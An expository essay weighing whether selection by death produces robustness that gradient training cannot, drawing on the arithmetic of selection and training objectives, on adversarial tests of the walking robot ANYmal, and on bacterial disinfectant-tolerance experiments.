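# Does selection by death produce robustness that gradient training cannot?

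## The claim and the terms it needs

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when something disturbs it. For example, a goat that slips on a scree slope usually catches itself and walks on. Goats gained this ability through natural selection, in which a population changes because some variants leave more copies of themselves than others. Much of that difference comes from which variants die early. Engineers make most AI models by gradient training, which involves no death. They measure the error in the outputs of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, then shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many times.

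Some researchers suspect that selection by death and gradient training produce different kinds of reliability. The dispute is about rare, catastrophic disturbances. A *lethal event* is a disturbance that ends an organism's life or a model's trial and so rules out any later gain. The claim is that selection by lethal events produces a robustness that gradient training cannot.

### The claim at full strength

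Richard Dawkins writes in the first chapter of *River Out of Eden* that "Not a single one of our ancestors died in infancy." They also survived every other danger they met before they bred. If any one of them had made a fatal mistake before then, we would not exist, however well the others did on average. When a model makes a mistake on one training example, its average error rises slightly and training continues. A model that gives one disastrous answer in a hundred thousand therefore has almost the same average error as a model that gives none. On this view, animals are reliable because every one of their ancestors had to survive to breed, and training puts no such requirement on a model.

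The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a blunt recent version of the claim in *The space of minds*. He writes that animals developed among many tasks and opponents, "where failing at any task means death". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, developed through imitation of human text, rewards on sets of problems, and company tests of which version users prefer. He attributes their uneven abilities, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", to the lack of that penalty. The line about death is too strong, since a lion that misses a zebra can hunt again. Karpathy is also explaining unevenness across tasks more than collapse under a rare shock, though a rare shock is in effect a task that hardly ever comes up in training.

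Death adapts a population only where heritable differences affect who dies. An unbroken line of surviving ancestors doesn't show that this happened, because every ancestor by definition lived long enough to breed, whether by luck or by skill. If a volcano kills nine goats in ten regardless of their traits, every later goat descends from survivors, but none is any better at surviving volcanoes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an older argument for the claim in *Robots That Rove* (1984). He argued that moving about exposes an animal to danger, "say over the edge of a cliff", and that danger together with opportunity put mobile animals under strong selection pressure for a billion years. Octopuses, birds and mammals moved about and became intelligent independently, while clams and plants stayed put and did not. Moravec expected the same pressures to act on robots, but his own illustration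 shows another way to make them safe. He imagined Uranus, a wheeled robot in his laboratory, going to fetch a cup through the third door of a corridor. Its door recogniser misses a door with posters on it, so the robot turns in at the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell. A constantly running program called Detect-Cliff detects the drop, and a companion program takes over the wheels and backs the robot away. The robot has this safeguard because a programmer knew about stairs, and no robot had to be destroyed to produce it.

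Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist, and his colleague Kingson Man emphasize the individual's own exposure to harm more than the deaths of its ancestors. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they argued that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own goal, as living things do through homeostasis, the regulation of body states within limits compatible with life. They predicted that such machines would work better across a range of environments. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven presented a small network that could harm its own ability to learn. They criticized earlier simulated evolution, writing that at best the designer's fitness function had culled a population, a fact "not appreciated by the simulated agents themselves".

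The advocates do not all make the same claim. Karpathy's argument requires a lineage from which failures were eliminated. Man and colleagues' argument requires an agent that has something to lose now. A goat meets both conditions, but a machine could meet either one without the other.

### A robot that may fall

A walking robot illustrates the two processes. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. At each step, the simpler of the two policies they studied takes in 48 numbers, including the commanded speed, the direction of gravity and the position of each of the twelve joints, and outputs targets for the joints.

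Engineers usually train such a policy by *reinforcement learning* (RL). They reward simulated robots at each time step, for instance for keeping to the commanded speed, and use gradients to adjust the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. If a robot falls, the trial stops. The simulator puts the robot back on its feet, and the same network, slightly changed, tries again.

To train the same robot by selection instead, engineers make a hundred copies of its policy with small random differences in the weights and run each copy over the same course. They delete the copies that let the robot fall, duplicate the ones that keep it upright, and add new random changes to the duplicates. They don't work out which weight caused a fall. If the random changes produce policies that reliably keep the robot upright, such policies fill the population over many generations.

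### Do the two processes differ at all?

Several theorists think selection and gradient training are more alike than they look. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) took a single network, rather than a population, changed all its weights at random by small amounts, and kept or rejected each change according to its effect on the error. In the strictest version, they kept a change only if the error did not rise. They proved that, for small enough changes, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise added. They also noted that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate the network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

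In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) starts from the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of a trait changes in a population. He derives one general form that covers natural selection, gradient descent and the updating of beliefs by probability. Frank explicitly presents this as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. That limits what it can settle, because two processes can share this form and still produce different results.

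In *Direct From Darwin* (2026), Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, makes the boldest statement: "Fitness gradients are what selection implicitly and automatically computes." He gives an example in which selection works by death. A population sits in a maze where all variants in the corridors are equally fit and any that mutate into a wall die at once. Mutation spreads the population along the corridors, death removes the variants that hit the walls, and eventually some variants reach the exit. He also cites his own earlier result that an objective already used in machine learning also serves as a model of childhood mortality, in which every failed task carries a small chance of death. That would make death another way of expressing an average. His derivation assumes asexual reproduction, continuously variable genes, and fitness that does not depend on what the rest of the population is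 doing. Goats fit these assumptions badly because they mate and compete with rivals.

These results equate how selection and gradient training optimize an objective, but leave open whether anyone has given both the same objective. Karpathy considers the objective the most important difference, ahead of the learning algorithm. If he is right, the word "cannot" is the weak point in the claim, because an engineer can write lethal events into the training objective.

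### Three kinds of robustness

Testing the claim requires separating three kinds of robustness. *Environmental robustness* is maintaining performance when the surroundings or the body change, such as on wet rock, under a heavier load, or with a damaged leg. *Parameter robustness* is maintaining performance when a network's weights or an organism's genes change at random. *Adversarial robustness* is maintaining performance when an opponent chooses the disturbance to cause failure.

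The robot ANYmal shows that a policy can have environmental robustness without adversarial robustness. The more advanced policy that Shi and colleagues examined had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in demanding underground sites, and its designers had built it to withstand random noise and pushes. Shi and colleagues trained a second policy to make the robot fall, penalizing it for every moment the robot stayed up, and kept the disturbances within ranges a robot might really meet. A well-timed sequence of small disturbances could unbalance the robot even on flat ground.

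Adversarial robustness is also always relative to a set of permitted disturbances. In a test on the simpler policy, the opponent could push the walking robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in one direction only, and the robot fell. The researchers retrained the robot against those pushes, then let a new opponent push from either side. The new opponent toppled it mostly by pushing from the side left out of the retraining. If no opponent can topple a robot with a given set of pushes, random pushes from that set won't topple it either, but this doesn't show whether the robot would stay upright on ice.

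Parameter robustness is common in living things, but its degree varies widely. More than 95 per cent of single-letter mutations in the roundworm *C. elegans* have no detectable effect, while viruses tolerate only 20 to 40 per cent of theirs. Selection can favour this robustness directly. Grimmer cites experiments with self-copying computer programs in which high mutation rates favoured variants whose mutants still worked over variants with the best peak performance, an effect known as "survival of the flattest". But parameter robustness need not help a robot on a slope. If a policy's final-layer weights are all zero, it holds the legs still whatever the sensor readings. Scrambling every earlier weight then has no effect, but the first hard push will knock the robot over. Conversely, a good controller stored as a compressed file may keep a robot walking over any terrain, even though one wrong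 bit in the file can ruin it.

### What "lethal" bundles together

Death is several things at once, and on the walking robot an engineer can switch them on separately.

Four features of death need separate terms, shown here with a robot that can fall while walking a course. The *size of the penalty* is the number of points a fall subtracts, which may be one or a thousand. The penalty can also have an *all-or-nothing form*, where a policy that wobbles along the course gets the same score as one that strides along it, and a policy that falls gets zero. Fitness in Grimmer's maze works similarly, staying constant in the corridors and dropping to zero at the walls. The *loss of all later gains* occurs because a fall ends the trial, so even if the fall itself carries no penalty, the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterward. Finally, the *removal of the loser from the population*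 means that the policy that fell leaves no copies.

In ordinary RL, a policy that falls already loses the rewards it would have earned later, and an engineer can add a penalty of any size for falling. But if most steps bring a small negative reward, such as a penalty for energy use, the best-scoring policy may be the one that falls immediately and avoids the remaining steps. A genetic algorithm, the standard name for the delete-and-copy procedure, removes policies, but the removal need not be all-or-nothing. If it ranks policies by average distance walked, a policy that falls once in fifty walks can easily avoid removal.

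How far "cannot" holds depends on which of these features makes animals reliable. If it is size and lost gains, gradient training can have both. The all-or-nothing form is harder to reproduce, because a flat score has no slope to follow. Ordinary gradient training of a single network has no removal at all, so the claim is strongest if removal turns out to matter. But removal also discards information that gradient training uses. A network under gradient training gets a detailed correction from its own fall, down to which joint moved when, whereas deleting a policy loses that detail and only makes the population one policy smaller.

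### Inborn and learned control

Evolution and learning within a lifetime are separate processes, and describing an animal as a model that evolution trained treats them as one. In the LessWrong forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out that natural selection works on the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, so gradient descent corresponds better to the learning an animal does during its life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, broadly agreed in his reply, saying he thinks evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He also named an opposing school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also separates evolution from lifetime learning, and calls evolution a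 bad analogy for AI training.

Some control is inborn. Karpathy's example, as summarized in TeamDay's *Andrej Karpathy*, is the zebra that runs minutes after birth. Standard AI training has no equivalent because it starts from a blank slate "by engineering fiat", as Grimmer complains in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. Selection can also produce a readiness to learn without any visible skill. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) ran a genetic algorithm that gave each network some gradient training before scoring it, but passed only its starting weights to its offspring. On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. But on a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations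 of evolution cut the gradient training a network needed from 1,597 rounds to 148. The journal judged the evidence incomplete.

Inborn and learned control also affect each other. Learning doesn't alter an animal's genes, but it affects which genes survive, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. A young goat that quickly learns to keep away from edges can grow up without any inborn fear of them. Over generations, genes that produce something close to the learned habit may then spread, or learning may make those genes less necessary and slow their spread. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolved chess programs, cites earlier work in which the effect sped up or slowed down evolution depending on how stable the environment was.

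The distinction matters a great deal for lethal events because an animal cannot learn from its own death. Animals either inherit their reliability against such events or learn it from near misses, milder versions and the deaths of others. The claim is therefore strongest for inborn control. Learned control resembles a trained model's in the respect at issue, because an animal learns only from events it survives.

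### What would count as evidence

Comparing a goat with a robot settles very little, because they differ in body, senses and length of history, and the lineages that failed cannot be counted. A fairer test would train the same network once by selection and once by gradient, with the same lethal events and the same amount of experience, and then expose both versions to disturbances that neither has met. The result would favour the claim if the selected version failed less often, kept that advantage when the gradient-trained version faced the same penalties and lost the same later rewards, and lost the advantage once the experimenter stopped removing losers. An advantage in parameter robustness alone would not be enough to support the claim.

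Evidence against the claim would include gradient-trained systems that become just as reliable once engineers find the rare failures and train on them, and populations with a long record of survival that collapse at the first danger of a new kind. Because the claim is that gradient training "cannot" produce this robustness, a single gradient-trained system that matched its selected counterpart under lethal events would refute it. Brittle gradient-trained systems, however many, would show only that engineers have not succeeded so far.

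Rare events also take many trials to measure. A robot that gets through 100 trials without a fall might still have a 3% chance of falling in each trial, since a robot with that failure rate would complete 100 trials without a fall about one time in twenty. Most laboratory comparisons are therefore better at detecting large differences in common failures than small differences in rare ones, and the claim is about rare failures.

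## The arithmetic of rare lethal events

Selection and gradient training both weight a danger by how often it occurs. A danger that kills one goat in a hundred thousand barely changes the average number of kids per goat, just as a model's rare disastrous answer barely changes its average error. The two processes differ when a danger strikes a whole population at once or when an engineer can produce the danger on demand.

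### Dangers that strike one animal at a time

Suppose a rockfall hits a goat with probability p during its life, and a heritable trait, such as quicker reflexes, raises the goat's chance of surviving it by D. The trait also has an ordinary cost c, such as the food that extra muscle needs, and goats with the trait pay this cost whether or not a rock ever falls. If D and c are both shares of the offspring a goat would otherwise leave, the trait's net advantage is about

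s = pD − c

Biologists call s the selection coefficient. If D is 0.5 and the trait reduces a goat's number of offspring by 0.1 per cent, selection favours it only when rockfalls hit more than one goat in 500.

Even a trait with no drawbacks may fail to spread. Some goats leave many kids and others few for reasons unrelated to their genes, so traits become more or less common by chance. This random drift is stronger in small populations. Biologists measure it with the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same amount of drift. Drift outweighs selection when s is below roughly 1/(2Ne). *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the borderline at 1/Ne, but the change from drift to selection is gradual, so the factor of two matters little. *GTDrift*, a data resource on genetic drift, calls this limit on selection the "drift barrier".

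With an Ne of 10,000, the threshold for s is 0.00005. A cost-free trait with a D of 0.5 reaches it only if the danger strikes at least one life in 10,000. If the danger is rarer, the trait spreads or disappears almost as if it had no effect on survival, even though it still saves some of the goats that have it.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026) estimated Ne for 120 species from their genetic diversity and mutation rates. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 16 million for protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. When D is 0.5, the rarest danger that selection can act on occurs in about one life in Ne, so the limit is about one in 61,000 for a typical mammal and one in 16 million for a typical protist. Having more individuals lowers this limit surprisingly little, since a tenfold increase in estimated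 actual numbers across species went with only a 1.23-fold increase in Ne.

In pD − c, death counts only as lost offspring. A danger that kills one goat in 1,000 has the same weight as a parasite that reduces every goat's offspring by a thousandth. D cannot exceed 1, because a goat can lose no more than all the offspring it would have had.

The best-known argument that death gives selection extra force comes from Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species*. They adapted an Aesop fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. They called this the "life-dinner principle" and expected it to put prey ahead of predators in their evolutionary race. Dawkins later described an opposing effect, the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits rarely or never have to outrun one, so selection for speed in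 rabbits is weak, while every fox has to catch rabbits.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked out which effect wins. In their model, each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, a share k of attacks kill, and there are R prey animals per predator. Each prey animal therefore dies of predation at a rate of ak/R. A predator does not die from one missed meal, but poor hunting raises its death rate by b/(ak), where b measures how sensitive it is to starvation. If predators and prey die of other causes at the same rate, selection is stronger on the prey only when

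b < (ak)²/R

For instance, if each predator makes one attack per unit of time and half of attacks succeed, b must be below 0.025 when there are ten prey per predator, and below 0.0025 when there are a hundred. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often heavily, so the rare-enemy effect is easily the stronger. In a second model, McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both species evolve. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators could end up succeeding in nearly every attack. Predators never ended up failing in nearly every attack, because failing that often put them under strong selection to improve. An enemy that is rarely met can therefore be lethal at nearly every meeting for as long as the species exists.

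### Dangers that strike everyone at once

Scattered deaths average out across a large population. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give the example of a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two nests. Each nest has an even chance of flooding. She raises one chick on average either way, but her result varies less with two nests. If nests flood independently, this lower variation gives almost no advantage in a large population, because the many single nests that fail balance the many that succeed. Even a small drawback to building a second nest would outweigh it.

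A flood that hits every nest in the same year is different, because no successful nests elsewhere make up for the losses. A lineage's numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so its long-run growth depends on the product of its yearly results. The right measure is the geometric mean: the nth root of the product of n generations' growth factors, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. One zero makes the whole product zero. Starrfelt and Kokko give a useful approximation:

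geometric mean ≈ m − rv/(2m)

Here m is the ordinary average number of offspring, v is the variance in that number between individuals, and r is the correlation in offspring number between individuals with the same genes. When dangers strike individuals independently in a large population, r is almost zero and the ordinary average determines which trait spreads. When all individuals with the same genes have the same luck, r is 1 and the variance counts in full.

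They illustrate this with plants that face wet and dry years with equal probability. A wet-year specialist has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones, an average of 0.8. A generalist has a fitness of 0.785 every year. Despite its lower average, the generalist eventually replaces the specialist, because the specialist's geometric mean is only 0.775. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for giving up some average success in return for steadiness. Some bacteria do this by keeping a few cells dormant.

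The same calculation gives a limit on how rare a catastrophe can be. Suppose a thick coat costs goats 1% of their offspring every generation and raises survival in a catastrophic winter from 1% to 50%. If such winters come with probability q per generation, the coat pays in the long run when

q × ln(0.50/0.01) > −ln(0.99)

So q must be above about 1/390, meaning that the winters must come more often than once every 390 generations. Over 390 generations, a loss of 1% each time makes thick-coated goats about 50 times rarer relative to the others, and one winter cancels this by making them 50 times more common. If the same danger struck goats independently, selection would favour the coat only if more than about one goat in 49 met it each generation. In this example, a shared catastrophe can therefore be about eight times rarer than a danger that strikes goats independently and still favour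 the coat.

If goats without the coat had no chance of surviving a catastrophic winter, the logarithm would be infinite and selection would favor the coat however rare such winters were. But this result assumes an infinite population in which some goats always have thick coats. A real population can lose the trait between catastrophic winters. After 1,000 generations without one, a herd of 10,000 that started with half its goats thick-coated would be expected to contain fewer than one thick-coated goat. The next catastrophic winter could then kill the whole herd.

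King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, calculated how often a rare environment must recur for selection to favour bet-hedging by a given ratio in a finite population. For a ratio of ten to one in a population of 10,000, their approximate condition requires the environment to occur at least once every 3,200 generations or so. Their simplified model assumes very rare mutations and individuals that switch strategy in only one direction.

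In *Alternative responses to rare selection events*, Haaland and Botero (2019) simulated 5,000 birds nesting in reeds. Predators took more chicks from higher nests, while floods destroyed every nest below a fixed height. When floods were frequent and widespread and the birds bred only a few times in their lives, the population evolved to nest just above the flood line. When floods were patchy or the birds bred many times, the population evolved to nest on the ground.

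Some populations died out because floods were rare. When floods covered the whole area but came only about once in twenty generations, and birds had just one or two broods in a lifetime, ground-nesting mutants often took over between floods. The next flood could then leave too few survivors. Haaland and Botero also changed the floods after 2,000 generations. Repeated lethal floods had led some populations to nest just above the old flood line, which left them vulnerable to higher floods. Ground-nesting populations were vulnerable to more frequent or more widespread floods.

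### The same event in gradient training

For a model, suppose that a share p of the situations it meets in training are of a rare, dangerous kind. Its average error is

L = (1 − p) × L(ordinary) + p × L(rare)

The gradient divides in the same way, so the rare event contributes p times its own gradient. A change to the weights that lowers the rare error by D and raises the ordinary error by c reduces the average only if pD is larger than about c. This is the same trade-off as for the goats, except that D has no upper limit here, because an engineer can set the penalty for a disaster at a thousand or a million times that for an ordinary mistake.

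An event that never appears in training contributes nothing to the gradient, however large its penalty. The chance that n random samples contain no event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 therefore has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples. If it does appear once, an enormous penalty can cause a single update large enough to damage the model's ordinary performance.

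An engineer who can generate the event need not wait for it. They can *oversample* it, so that it makes up a larger share q of the training data:

L(reweighted) = (1 − q) × L(ordinary) + q × L(rare)

Raising the event's share of the training examples from p = 1 in 100,000 to q = 1 in 10 gives it 10,000 times as much weight, which may make the model overcautious. An engineer who only wants to measure the original average more reliably can multiply each rare example's error by p/q and each ordinary example's error by (1 − p)/(1 − q). This cancels the oversampling on average, while the model still trains on many more examples of the event.

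An engineer can also ignore frequency entirely and train against the worst case. If w stands for the network's weights and d for a disturbance from a permitted set, the objective is

minimize over w: the maximum over d of L(w, d)

In practice, a search program looks for the disturbance that currently does the most damage, gradient training adjusts the weights to reduce that damage, and the two steps repeat. The probability p doesn't appear in the formula, so a disturbance that would occur once in a million years counts as much as an everyday one if it causes the largest error. Engineers use versions of this method, called adversarial training, on image classifiers and language models. It protects only against disturbances in the permitted set, as with ANYmal's one-sided pushes, and only to the extent that the search finds the worst of them.

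Rocks fall on wild goats at the natural rate, so selection in the wild can't oversample rare disasters the way gradient training can. This advantage comes more from control over the environment than from gradients, because an engineer who trains robots by selection in a simulator can also make every tenth trial a disaster.

### Averages and final losses

An ordinary average can hide the risk of a permanent loss. Suppose a herd has a 99% chance of doubling each year and a 1% chance of dying out. Its average yearly growth factor is 1.98, but its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. A simulated robot that scores 100 points in each of 99 trials and zero in the hundredth averages 99 points. The simulator restarts it after the failure, so it keeps the points from its other trials.

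Engineers can imitate the herd's situation by training the robot to maximize the average logarithm of its score, which is the same objective as geometric-mean fitness. The gradient of log S, where S is the score, is 1/S times the gradient of S. If a trial scores 0.01, its gradient therefore gets 100 times the weight of the gradient from a trial that scores 1. The logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so the program needs a small positive minimum score to run. This minimum makes a final loss very large but finite.

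A tail-risk objective concentrates on the worst results without needing a logarithm. One common version, conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction t of trials:

tail loss = (1/t) × average of (loss if the trial is among the worst fraction t, otherwise zero)

If t is 1%, a disaster that occurs in one trial in 10,000 makes up 1% of what the model trains on instead of 0.01%. If t equals the disaster's probability, the model trains only on the disaster. But both objectives work only if the disaster appears among the samples, because changing the weight of an event that never occurred has no effect.

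Long trials also make gradient training far more sensitive to rare falls, because the robot misses more later reward when it falls. If a robot has a one in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, a trial limited to 1,000 steps loses about 5% of its expected reward to falls. In a trial with no time limit, halving that risk doubles the expected reward.

Most of the deaths that shaped goats were probably scattered events such as slips, infections and attacks by predators. For those, selection favours the trait with the best ordinary average, much as gradient training does. The logarithm matters when a catastrophe hits much of the population at once. So if death gives animals something that an average cannot, it is likely to come from these shared disasters, though a population can lose its protection between them.

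### How much information selection can use

Selection can also adapt a population only by a limited amount in each generation. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Keeping a fraction f of the candidates narrows the possibilities by a factor of 1/f, which yields at most log₂(1/f) bits per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 offspring, of which only two survive to breed. Selection then provides at most three bits, shared among all the traits under selection.

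Rare deaths provide very little information. If a danger kills one goat in 10,000 each generation, the surviving fraction f is 0.9999, which yields at most 0.00014 bits per generation. At that rate, the herd would need about 7,000 generations to gain one bit.

This limit is too strict for some populations. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound, proportional to the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies. The old limit holds when selection is strong enough to fix a gene in one generation, but under weak selection a population of N individuals can gain up to N times as much information for the same variation in fitness. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits of information about a trait, although selection on each gene was below the drift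 threshold. Many slight biases added up to a large change in the trait. A rare danger can therefore shape a trait that depends on many genes, if the trait as a whole gives enough of an advantage to outweigh drift.

Artificial selection is also limited in how much it can learn from its trials. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) shows that an algorithm that uses only the ranking of m trials gets at most log₂(m!) bits from them, where m! is the number of possible orders. For 100 robot policies, that is about 525 bits, or a little over five per policy. Gradient training of a network with a million weights produces a number for each weight at every step, though many of these numbers may be noisy or redundant. Gradient training therefore learns much faster from an event it has sampled, but neither method learns anything about an event that is missing from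 all its trials.

### When selection becomes gradient training

Selection and gradient training make the same changes to a network under some conditions. Whitelam and colleagues proved this for a single mutating network. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a similar result for a method that tests many variants at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient training, estimates the error from a small random batch of examples at each step. The evolutionary method makes N randomly changed copies of the current network, scores each on the batch, and keeps the best one.

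Kucharavy and colleagues proved that the step chosen this way converges to the SGD step as N approaches infinity and the maximum size of the changes approaches zero. Over a tiny distance, a smooth error surface is almost a tilted plane. The best of very many small changes is therefore the one that points most directly down the slope, which is the direction of the SGD step. The proof requires the surface to be smooth around the current weights and the gradient to be nonzero.

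The theorem's genetic model assumes one copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations rare enough that each spreads or disappears before the next one arrives. The theorem excludes methods that combine weights from several tested networks, including many evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with crossover, the computing equivalent of sexual recombination. Realistic populations are also far from the infinite size the theorem requires. In a network with only 1,000 weights, fewer than one random change in 10⁶⁰ points within 60 degrees of the gradient. A population of realistic size therefore finds changes that improve the score but point mostly in other directions, and Kucharavy and colleagues treat the difference as a kind of added noise.

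Lethal events can break these last two conditions. With an all-or-nothing score, the surface is flat between cliffs, so the gradient there is zero, but selection can still discard the robots that fall. Averaging each robot's score over many varied courses makes the surface smoother, because a small change in the robot's weights then slightly changes how often it falls. Where the theorem does apply, selection has no advantage in handling rare dangers, because both methods score the network on the same batch. If that batch contains no lethal event, neither method trains the network to avoid one.

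### Measuring a failure that has not happened

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a robot that has completed 100 trials without a fall might still fall in 3% of trials. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

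An engineer would need 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a robot's failure rate is below one in 100,000. At a minute each, those trials would take about 208 days of continuous walking. A biologist who watches goats on a cliff faces the same limit. In both cases, the bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

An engineer can use the same calculation to work out how much training data to collect. A random sample must contain about 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one event of probability p. For an event that happens once in a million trials, that is about three million examples.

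## Bacteria killed at intervals

Bacteria allow a much cleaner test of lethal selection than goats do. A flask holds billions of cells, and the experimenter controls how often they are poisoned, for how long, and roughly how many survive. Control flasks can get plain water instead, which shows how much of any change is due to the deaths.

### Resistance, tolerance and persistence

Bacteria can withstand a drug in three ways. *Resistance* is the ability to grow at a drug concentration that stops other cells from growing. Microbiologists measure it by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that prevents growth. *Tolerance* is the ability to survive a lethal concentration for a limited time, usually without growing. A tolerant strain can have the same MIC as an ordinary one, so the standard hospital test doesn't detect it. *Persistence* is tolerance in only a small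 part of a genetically identical population.

Balaban, Helaine and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence*, made the shape of the killing curve a main criterion for persistence. The number of cells still alive after time t is roughly

survivors = N × e^(−kt) + P × e^(−jt)

Here N is the number of ordinary cells at the start, P is the number of persisters, k is the rate at which ordinary cells die, and j is the much lower rate at which persisters die. The number of survivors falls steeply at first and then levels off, because by then nearly all the remaining cells are persisters.

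When persisters start growing again after a treatment, most of their descendants are ordinary cells, and the same treatment kills as large a share of them as before. But genes affect how often cells become persisters, and selection can act on that frequency.

Many persisters are dormant, and a few dormant cells barely slow a population's growth. *Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (2020) reports measurements of lag time, the delay before a starved cell starts growing again, in single cells of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cells with the shortest lag largely determined how fast the population regrew, because they multiplied exponentially before the others started growing. Cells with long lags barely affected regrowth, but they survived antibiotics.

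If 1% of the cells stay dormant while the rest double every hour, the population reaches any given size less than a minute later than if every cell had grown. If an antibiotic then kills all the growing cells, the dormant cells can restart the population, while a population without them dies out. Dormancy is a form of bet-hedging because it keeps the geometric mean of the population's growth factors above zero.

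### Fifteen minutes of disinfectant a day

In *Persistence against benzalkonium chloride promotes rapid evolution of tolerance during periodic disinfection*, Nordholt, Kanaris and colleagues (2021) grew six populations of *E. coli* for 24 hours, then exposed a dense sample of each to benzalkonium chloride, a common disinfectant, for 15 minutes. At first, about one cell in 10,000 to 100,000 survived. They moved part of each treated sample, with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 live cells, to fresh medium and repeated the cycle daily. Six control populations went through the same routine with water.

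Survival rose significantly after three cycles. After twelve, the share of cells that survived the 15-minute exposure was on average 2,200 times as large as in the ancestor. In the controls it rose less than fourfold. The MIC did not change, so the bacteria had become much better at surviving the disinfectant but no better at growing in it.

When Nordholt and colleagues regrew the survivors of a single treatment and treated them again, the same share survived as before. The lasting improvement came from mutations. All six populations had mutations in *lpxM* or *lpxL*, two genes involved in building the cell's outer membrane. In four of the six strains examined closely, the cell surface had become less negatively charged, so less of the positively charged disinfectant probably sticks to it. Disabling *lpxM* in another, unevolved strain of *E. coli* raised survival only about 35-fold, so other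 mutations probably contributed too.

The evolved strains grew 10 to 25% more slowly than the ancestor, and the most tolerant tended to grow the slowest. A rough calculation shows why they spread anyway. Regrowth after the first treatments took about 20 doublings. A mutant that grows 25% more slowly doubles only about 15 times in the same period, so each survivor leaves about one-thirtieth as many descendants. But if the mutant survives the disinfectant 2,000 times as often, its ratio to the ancestor still rises about 60-fold in each cycle. In Nordholt and colleagues' simulations, a single mutant among 100,000 ordinary cells drove the ancestor to extinction within five or six days.

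The evolved populations also survived better when the exposure lasted 24 hours, almost 100 times as long as the one that had selected them. Advocates of lethal selection would hope for this kind of result, because the protection extended beyond the danger that produced it, though only to a longer dose of the same chemical. Cells that survive the first 15 minutes die slowly afterwards, so a change that leaves more cells alive at that point will probably leave more alive a day later.

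### Severity and timing

Milder killing had much less effect. In *Differential Selection for Survival and for Growth in Adaptive Laboratory Evolution Experiments* (2024), Schmidt, Täschner and colleagues used a dose of benzalkonium chloride that killed only about 40% of the cells. Each day, they exposed six populations to it for four hours, then washed it out before the main period of growth. After 15 days, these populations survived the disinfectant no better than controls that had never been exposed to it. In the four populations they sequenced, no mutated gene had spread to more than 38% of the cells, whereas in five of the six populations from the lethal experiment, at least one had spread to every cell.

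The simple limit of log₂(1/f) bits per round, where f is the fraction of cells that survives, suggests why. Killing 40% provides at most 0.7 bits, while sparing one in 10,000 provides up to 13. Schmidt and colleagues also passed on a smaller share of each culture, so chance had a larger effect.

Six other populations grew with the disinfectant still present. Only these populations evolved a higher minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. Killing cells before growth did not improve their ability to grow in disinfectant, because that ability did not affect which cells left descendants.

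Bacteria can also adapt to the length of each treatment. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (2014), Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to high doses of the antibiotic ampicillin for three, five or eight hours at a time. The bacteria first evolved a longer lag before growing, with no change in resistance, and the new lag matched the length of the treatment. Tom Coenye, a microbiologist who was not involved in the study, told the journalist Akst that he was surprised the bacteria could adjust their lag "just as much as they need to".

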